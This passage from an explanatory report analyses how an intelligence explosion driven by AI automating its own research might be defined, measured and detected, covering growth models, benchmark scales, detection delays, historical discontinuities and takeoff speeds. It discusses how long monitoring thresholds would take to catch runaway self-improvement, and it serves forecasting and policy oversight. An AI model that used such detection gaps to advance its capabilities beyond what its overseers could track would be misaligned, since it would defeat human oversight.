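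Chan and colleagues try to account for smarter systems by having A measure training efficiency, so that a rise in A means a more capable model. They must then assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. They note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The equation therefore best fits the earlier test machine of ordinary ability that its owner runs as millions of copies. That machine was the hardest of the four cases to classify as a superintelligence or not, so even a completed explosion in A would not settle whether superintelligence had arrived.

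### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example for the software loop, assuming that AI has taken over all AI research. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The ratio of λ to β is 1.39, and so is Ord's exponent, but the two are nearly equal only because β is close to 1.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the computing power needed to train a given model. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original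 pace takes about five weeks.

They stop there, but the series continues:

| Doubling | How long it takes | Months since the start | Software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.50 | 2 times the start |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.92 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.52 | 8 times |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.16 | 512 times |
| 20th | 18 hours | 18.67 | About a million times |
| 30th | 70 minutes | 18.75 | About a billion times |

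The whole series sums to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The model behind the forecast of tenfold progress, which sounds dramatic but possible, also implies that AI becomes infinitely good less than two months later.

The forecast still has some value. Exponential growth is a good model of bacteria in a dish until they run out of food, and Ord argues that a curve heading for infinity could likewise be a good model of part of an explosion until something stops it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their model breaks down in the limit, and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. But the table shows that the model runs into trouble long before the curve reaches infinity. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, while a large training run currently takes three months or more. By the ninth doubling, the company would have to double the quality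 of its software every two weeks. It might manage this by repeatedly improving one trained model, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but the equation leaves out the time that training takes.

An upper limit on software quality would not solve the problem either. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion (13 orders of magnitude) before it reaches physical limits. That is 43 doublings. In this series the 43rd doubling takes about two minutes, so the model becomes implausible while software still has plenty of room to improve.

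The date is also less certain than the direction. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research labour would multiply progress by 2.6, whereas duplicated effort would make progress less than double. Ord's version of the equation caps λ at 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. But lowering λ alone would be unfair, because researchers estimate both numbers from the same history, and lowering one usually lowers the other. In the figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for the whole economy, the estimate of β is 3.1 with λ set at 1 and 2.4 with λ set at 0.75, so the ratio of λ to β is about 0.3 either way.

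Suppose the ratio in the software example stays at 1.39 but λ is 1. Progress still accelerates, but it becomes ten times faster after about 23 months and infinitely fast after about 26. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but when it reaches these speeds depends on the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to estimate from the history of research.

### How uncertain the returns are

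The ratio is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. But their 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues report in an endnote, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

Outcomes vary widely within these intervals. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.73, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and the ninth takes almost two years. If r is 3.2, the model reaches infinity in less than six months. Other estimates are no more precise. Davidson and colleagues report a central figure of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give the software loop alone about an even chance of producing accelerating progress. The chance rises to about 75% with chip technology included and 90% with all three loops, before allowing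 for obstacles such as regulation or war.

The intervals also leave out some sources of error. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which only roughly reflects the work done. More seriously, the data come from years in which companies were also buying far more chips, and some new methods help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power and small ones otherwise. Crediting all of that gain to research would overestimate r for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed.

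A deeper objection is that the scarcity of chips also limits research, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. If a company has a million AI researchers but can test only a few hundred ideas at a time, most of the researchers will be waiting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

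Whether this prevents a software-driven explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, the objection is much weaker. They can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale, but some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their findings were inconclusive.

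This dispute is about facts, so a better definition would not end it, but it does affect which definition is useful. A rule that applied only once r exceeded 1 would depend on a number that specialists cannot yet place above or below 1.

### Super-exponential growth without infinity

In the standard model, growth that outruns every exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is an accident of using a power of A. Consider this equation instead:

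dA/dt = A · log(A)

The percentage growth rate is now log(A), which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A never reaches infinity. If A starts at 10, it passes 100, 10,000 and 100 million at equal intervals, and the number of zeros doubles each time. Ord thinks such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another.

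His general test works for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if the integral is finite, as it is for f(A) = A² but not for f(A) = A · log(A). Few functions produce growth between exponential and singular, and Ord says this intermediate case would be only an interesting footnote if AI improved continuously.

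AI improves in rounds, however, rather than continuously. A company trains a model, uses it to do research, and then trains the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If each round takes three months, the company completes six in the 19 months of Chan and colleagues' example. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total after six rounds is finite too. The equation with A² reaches infinity in finite time if improvement is continuous, but with separate rounds it produces the same sort of growth as A · log(A).

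To reach infinity, the company has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite period. Ord proves that this happens under exactly two conditions:

1. The generation times, added together, have a finite sum.
2. The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

The first condition is demanding, because rounds can keep shrinking towards zero without meeting it. If the rounds take one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on, the total is two months and the condition holds. If they take one month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, and singular growth is impossible however much the models improve. Once the first condition holds, small improvements are enough, such as adding the same amount to A in every round. Solomonoff's example reaches infinity because each generation takes half as long as the last.

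Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero in practice. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but training a model takes months and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of the work and would probably run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. He thinks it quite plausible that each round will multiply A by a constant factor while the rounds get shorter until they reach some minimum length. Growth would then be super-exponential for a time, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off at some limit on ability. The exponential phase would look like the company whose progress is steady at ten times the old pace.

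Economists call the two kinds of extreme growth Type I and Type II growth explosions, terms that *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, takes from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit over time, as in the equation with A · log(A). In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. The paper also describes a permanent one-off rise in the growth rate, like that of the Industrial Revolution, which lifted global growth from near zero to over 2% a year. The tenfold company is closer to this than to either type of explosion.

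The two types apply to economic output, so they do not directly define an intelligence explosion. AI could get better at designing AI, and at little else, without causing either type. They do show that "explosive" has at least two precise meanings, and that faster exponential growth satisfies neither.

The types are much harder to distinguish in data than in theory. Ord imagines that some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. Someone who knew only the standard model would wrongly conclude that it does. If the three monthly growth rates were instead 10%, 15% and 30%, they would fit a curve that reaches infinity one month after the last reading. The two series differ only in the middle figure,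 and no current measure of AI progress is reliable enough to distinguish 15% from 20%.

### Acceleration that sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which first appeared in July 2026, offers a definition that does not depend on the distant future. In an accompanying note for METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two of the paper's economists explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its definitions conflict. They asked instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration".

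They define this as a situation in which AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If a company froze its staff and chips and its AI still improved faster and faster, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. If progress slowed down, its earlier speed depended on hiring and buying chips. The definition could mark the onset of an explosion because it depends on what is happening now, not on how the process ends. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion in their sense. This condition is stricter than their phrase "years into months", which a one-off tenfold speed-up would satisfy.

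The condition is a chain of three links, and each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplied together, they must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first link from two growth rates. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume research effort has too, which gives a return of 1, the ratio Chan and colleagues call r. For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and arrive at about 6.5. With these values, acceleration sustains itself if the second link is about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index makes a company's research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores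 one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching models would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Anthropic's models scored 16 points lower, the effect of AI on productivity was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value lower still, but they expect the effect of each point to grow as AI gets better at research.

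Their conclusion that there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet is reasonable, but the margin depends heavily on the first link. If the return to research is 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the threshold falls from 15% to about 11%, not far above the 9% estimate. If research effort has lately grown faster than they assume, perhaps because companies now run so many AI agents, the return is below 1 and the threshold rises. The three links show which numbers matter, but two of those numbers are little better than guesses.

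The definition also covers events that few people would call an intelligence explosion. AI may be good at improving only one part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a chip's arithmetic. If these use 50% of what the chip can do, no amount of research can more than double their efficiency. Progress might accelerate by itself for a few months and then stop. They call this a growth spurt, and it would meet the definition while it lasted. This is tolerable in an early warning, but a law that imposed a prohibition at the same point would have to deal with companies that met the definition only temporarily.

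### What an observer could see

In any version of the standard model that ends in infinity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. The pace of progress has therefore doubled when half the time has passed, and reaches ten times the original when nine-tenths has passed. In Chan and colleagues' example, which runs for 19 months, the tenfold point comes at 17 months. If that example came true, an official with access to a company's records would see progress at only twice its original speed after nine and a half months, with most of the acceleration still to come.

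That observation is compatible with every kind of growth described above. It could be the first half of a Type II explosion, the start of a Type I explosion, or a one-off gain that has already ended. More data from the same months would not help, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how it behaves all the way up. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the equation. A definition by mathematical form is the most exact of the three kinds, but nobody could apply it during the event. It is suited to models, but a treaty or forecasting question that used it could never be settled, since something would presumably stop the growth before infinity and people would have to argue about what the curve would have done.

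The cause is easier to see. The company's records would show whether AI systems were doing the research and whether the results went into the next model. They would also show the generation time, which Ord suggests governments require leading companies to report. If rounds stopped getting shorter, singular growth would be ruled out, though progress could still be far too fast for governments to keep up. But a photocopier company has a feedback loop too, so evidence of the cause could only give the official a reason to look more closely.

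Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to check, because it depends on what would happen if the company stopped hiring and buying chips, and no company is doing that. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading companies has been growing two- or threefold. The official would have to calculate the answer from the three links, which requires knowing what the company spends on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. A company could test the links by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or computing power, though that would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. The company could therefore estimate, with a wide margin of error, whether it had crossed the line, but outsiders would need its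 help.

The rate is the only part of these definitions that the official could observe directly, and only if someone had already chosen a measure and recorded its normal pace. The choice of measure matters because progress can accelerate on one measure and not on another. The threshold also matters. In the example, an alarm set at ten times the normal pace would sound less than two months before the model breaks down completely. An alarm set at twice the pace would sound about seven months earlier, but it would also go off if a company merely bought a lot of chips.

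## Measuring acceleration

Anyone who wants to detect acceleration must first choose a scale, and that choice can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating at all. Suppose a chess program's rating rises by 200 points a year, and each year it plays a long match against the same opponent, who is rated 2,000. An extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ignoring draws, the program's record would look like this:

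| Year | Rating | Odds of winning a game | Games won out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 2,200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 3 | 2,600 | 32 to 1 | 97 |
| 4 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99 |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially, and the number of games won rises by less each year. Ord criticises papers that call progress in chess AI merely linear, because a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. He is not sure that either scale is more natural.

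General measures of AI have the same problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score for each AI model. Their formula is:

score(m, b) = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Capability works much like a chess rating with tests as the opponents, since each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor.

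On this scale, the best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. Ho and his co-authors also convert their scores into time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. Measured in time horizons, the same steady improvement is exponential growth of about 7.6-fold a year.

### What survives a change of scale

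Growth that is super-exponential on one scale can be exponential or linear on another. In an example from the previous section, a quantity passes 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million at equal intervals. Its logarithm passes 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again gives 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which is linear growth.

Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, depends less on the choice of measure. Suppose a measure doubles whenever the time left before that date halves. The time left can halve infinitely often, so the measure doubles infinitely often. Each doubling adds a fixed amount to the measure's logarithm, so the logarithm also reaches infinity at that date. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that grow without bound together, so someone looking for singular growth need not choose between a measure and its logarithm.

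Anyone defining an intelligence explosion therefore faces a dilemma. Whether growth is singular does not depend on the choice among these scales, but no finite set of data can confirm that it is singular, as the previous section explained. An observer can see whether the growth rate has risen so far, but the answer depends on the scale. A law that relied on a rising growth rate would have to name the scale, and a company could reasonably ask why the legislature chose that one.

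Comparing dates instead of scores only partly avoids the problem. If AI reaches in 2027 a level that it would otherwise have reached in 2037, it is ten years ahead on every scale, because taking logarithms of the scores does not change the dates. This is an advantage of definitions such as "years into months". But analysts can only estimate the later date by extending the old trend, and their estimate depends on the scale they use, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

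### When infinity means full marks

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its error rate falls by two percentage points a month. At first it attempts an average of 10 tasks per failure. This rises to 12.5, 17, 25 and 50 over the next four months, then becomes infinite in the fifth, when the system stops failing. Over the same period, the share of tasks it gets right rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

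Ord makes this point with the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. He calls the infinity a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole included one at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that a different choice of coordinates removes this singularity but not the one at the centre.

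The percentage correct cannot exceed 100, so the two measures do not both grow without bound, and the result about logarithms does not apply. Ord thinks the time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still be unable to learn continually or think creatively. Another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. A forecast that time horizons will become infinite by a certain date could therefore come true without superintelligence.

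Computing efficiency can be misleading in the same way. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that performance on other problems may level off, even with unlimited computing power. Efficiency could then go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some intellectual work.

### Four yardsticks

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the system and estimates the task length, measured in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the result measures how difficult a task the system can do, and that the system usually works several times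 faster than a person.

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It seems to have grown faster since 2024, doubling every 89 days according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

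That reading is at the limit of the test, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. At one doubling every 89 days, AI would go in about ten months from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working month. METR would have to write enough month-long tasks in that time, and timing a person on just one takes a month. It already relies mostly on estimates for its long tasks, and had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

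The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks and removed 15. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for GPT-5, for example, rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, and the new doubling time is within the old margin of error. But a company could have crossed a legal limit on the speed of progress only because METR changed its test.

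The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index using the method of Ho and colleagues. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets its scale. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval included the central scores of several competitors.

The index covers many more kinds of test than the time horizon and is easy to update, because it reuses existing results. Its main weakness is that it describes uneven abilities with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. The result also depends on how researchers group the questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give its questions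 about twice the weight, even though the models' answers hadn't changed.

**Training efficiency** measures how much computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. It is the closest measure to software quality in the growth equations. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of about six each year, but their range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they had to know how much ability rises with computing power alone. They had suitable data for only three families of four models each. One family implied a fourfold annual gain and another a 20-fold gain.

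This uncertainty also affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is equivalent to slightly more than a sixfold gain a year. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold gain. Using that figure in the example would delay tenfold progress from 17 months to about 29.

**Economic output.** In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking in national accounts for signs of an explosion. In his model, growth accelerates if computers and software can replace other inputs, including workers, easily enough. Companies would buy more of them as they became cheaper, and a growing share of national income would go to owners of capital instead of workers. Nordhaus therefore tested whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital's share of income was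 rising, and whether the capital stock was growing faster than output. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His data predate today's AI systems, but the tests are still useful. Output covers the whole economy, and an AI company cannot raise it by training a model on test questions. World output was still growing by about 3% a year in the mid-2020s, so there was no economic explosion.

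In *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people could lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe before economic output visibly accelerated. This is plausible because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. If a few companies automated their own research, national statistics might at first show little more than their spending on chips and buildings. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better suited to checking long-term forecasts than to deciding when a safety duty should begin.

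### Has AI progress sped up?

The best evidence indicates that AI progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI analysed the 17 models that had set a new record on its index when they appeared. It fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to their scores. The bend fitted best at April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to 15. The 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The bent line fitted better in 80% to 90% of the datasets Epoch AI made by resampling its own, depending on how heavily it penalised the extra complexity.

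This comparison leaves open the possibility that progress followed a smooth curve instead of a bent line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and comparing how well they predicted later scores. It used four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

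Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

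WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate do not independently confirm a general speed-up, because they all lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

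More recent data suggest that progress sped up once. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. At the earlier rate, models would have reached Claude Fable 5's score in 2029, about three years later than they did. The index shows no sign of further acceleration up to the summer of 2026. New training methods and more computing power per answer are enough to explain the speed-up, so it is not evidence that AI systems had begun to accelerate their own development.

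### How long it takes to notice

The 2024 speed-up was hard to see at the time. In March 2025, METR's researchers reported that time horizons might have started to grow faster in 2024, but they had few data points. Ho and colleagues published their estimate in December 2025, about 20 months after the change it describes. They estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, slightly below the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

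A worked example shows why detection takes so long. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction band around its trend, which is where it expects the next record-setting model to score. Suppose the best model was exactly on the trend on 3 September 2026, at 165.3 points, and progress then suddenly doubled from 14 points a year to 28. Since September 2024 a new record has come about every 53 days. At that frequency, and with the band extended in a straight line into 2027, the results would be:

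| New record | Days after the speed-up | Score | Top of the band if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 53 | 169.4 | 173.3 |
| 2nd | 106 | 173.5 | 175.7 |
| 3rd | 159 | 177.6 | 178.2 |
| 4th | 212 | 181.8 | 180.6 |

The fourth model is the first to score above the band, seven months after the rate of progress doubled. Even then, one score above the band would be weak evidence, because one model in 20 should score that high by chance. With about seven records a year, the annual risk of at least one false alarm is roughly 30%. Waiting for a second model above the band would reduce that risk but take almost two more months.

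A more sensitive test detects acceleration sooner but raises more false alarms. In simulated data, the method of Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady. They recommend using it to decide when to investigate further. That false alarm rate is reasonable for an early warning but would be unacceptable for triggering a ban.

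The start of an explosion would be harder to see because the pace would rise gradually. Suppose every part of the progress that Epoch's index measures speeds up at the same rate as software in the 19-month example from Chan and colleagues. The seventh new record, about a year after the start, would be the first to score above the band. By then, progress would be almost three times as fast as at the start, and five months later it would be ten times as fast.

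That assumption is generous, because part of the index's rise comes from larger training runs, which would not speed up in a purely software-driven explosion. Estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest that better methods account for only a little over half of the rise. If only that part accelerated, the ninth record would be the first to score above the band, after nearly 16 months. Officials would then have about six weeks before progress became ten times as fast.

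These calculations also assume that outsiders can test each model as soon as it exists. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, and METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. By the ninth doubling in the example, software quality is doubling every 15 days, so a model could be well behind its successors by the time METR published its result. More frequent releases would give outsiders more data points, but a company might release fewer models during an intelligence explosion.

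Requiring an acceleration to last for some time reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold of five times the trend for three months. In the 19-month example, progress reaches five times its original pace after about 15 months, so the condition would be met after about 18, when progress would already be more than 20 times as fast as at the start. If officials recalculate the trend from recent data every few months, each increase raises the baseline, and a steady acceleration may never exceed the threshold. Such a rule therefore has to specify which years set its baseline.

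## Discontinuity and takeoff speed

A gradual acceleration may take officials a year or more to notice, but a large enough jump would show up in a single test result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), a study of historical technologies, measures the size of such a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came.

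AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate a technology skips. In one example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new version reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a point far from the trend line is not very surprising.

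The first nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. According to the study, chemists took about a thousand years to raise this figure from around 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 an atomic bomb reached about 4,500, which is 11 more doublings and would have taken roughly 5,600 years at the old rate. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, uses more exact data and arrives at around 7,000 years.

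The jump disappears if the measure is explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development costs, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it doesn't suggest that early nuclear weapons were a cheaper source of explosive power.

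| Event | Measure | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per dollar | No clear improvement |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a message longer than about 1,400 words | None, because a ship was faster |
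| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Cargo capacity, compared with an exponential trend | 416 years |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Cargo capacity, compared with a hyperbolic trend | 11 years |

How discontinuous an advance appears depends heavily on the curve that researchers fit to the past, as the ship *Great Eastern* shows. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with British warships, whose size had followed something close to a hyperbola that reached infinity in about 1869. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 years early, the most that any ship built at the time could have been, however large. Shipbuilders actually took about 40 years to build a longer one.

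AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Sixty-three events caused these discontinuities, but only ten events caused one that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends had such a discontinuity. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have discontinuities. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a substantial discontinuity.

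Some jumps occur because a technology has to pass a threshold before it enters the record. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress did not affect the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. Grace makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles. Rockets were gaining speed more quickly than planes, and a rocket has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean, so someone who followed both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump.

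### Fast, accelerating and jumping progress

People often treat "AI progress is fast", "AI progress is accelerating" and "AI progress will jump" as versions of the same claim. These invented test scores show how they differ:

| Year | Fast | Accelerating | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 200 | 103 | 102 |
| 3 | 250 | 107 | 152 |
| 4 | 300 | 115 | 153 |
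| 5 | 350 | 131 | 154 |

The fast series gains 50 points every year, so on this scale it never accelerates or jumps. The accelerating series gains the least over the five years, but its annual gain doubles each year, and if that continued, it would overtake the fast series in the ninth year. The jumping series gains one point a year except in year 3, when it gains 50. That is a discontinuity of 49 years, but progress afterwards is as slow as before.

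A government would need to prepare for each of these differently. If progress is fast but steady, the government can plan ahead but will have to update its rules often. If progress is accelerating, slow progress in the first few years is no reason to wait. A jump may give no warning in the measure that officials are watching, so any rule for dealing with it must already be in force.

Jumps and faster growth seem to have often come together in the past. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress.

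The distinction between fast and discontinuous progress also matters in arguments about AI risk. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that people who seemed to have changed their basic assumptions about AI safety had mostly become less confident that progress would be discontinuous. Someone who doubts that progress will be discontinuous can still expect it to be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but very steep.

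### Rival definitions of takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long this takes. AI Impacts summarises his categories as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A takeoff of three weeks falls between fast and moderate, but that gap is easy to close. Deciding when a takeoff starts and ends is harder, because people disagree about what counts as human level and what counts as superintelligence.

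The AI researcher Paul Christiano avoids both terms by using world output to define takeoff speed. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

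*A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could be. Suppose that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures are:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
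| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output grew at any ordinary rate. It doubles again in the fifth year, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. Yet AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years, and the growth figures still look normal at the end of the first year.

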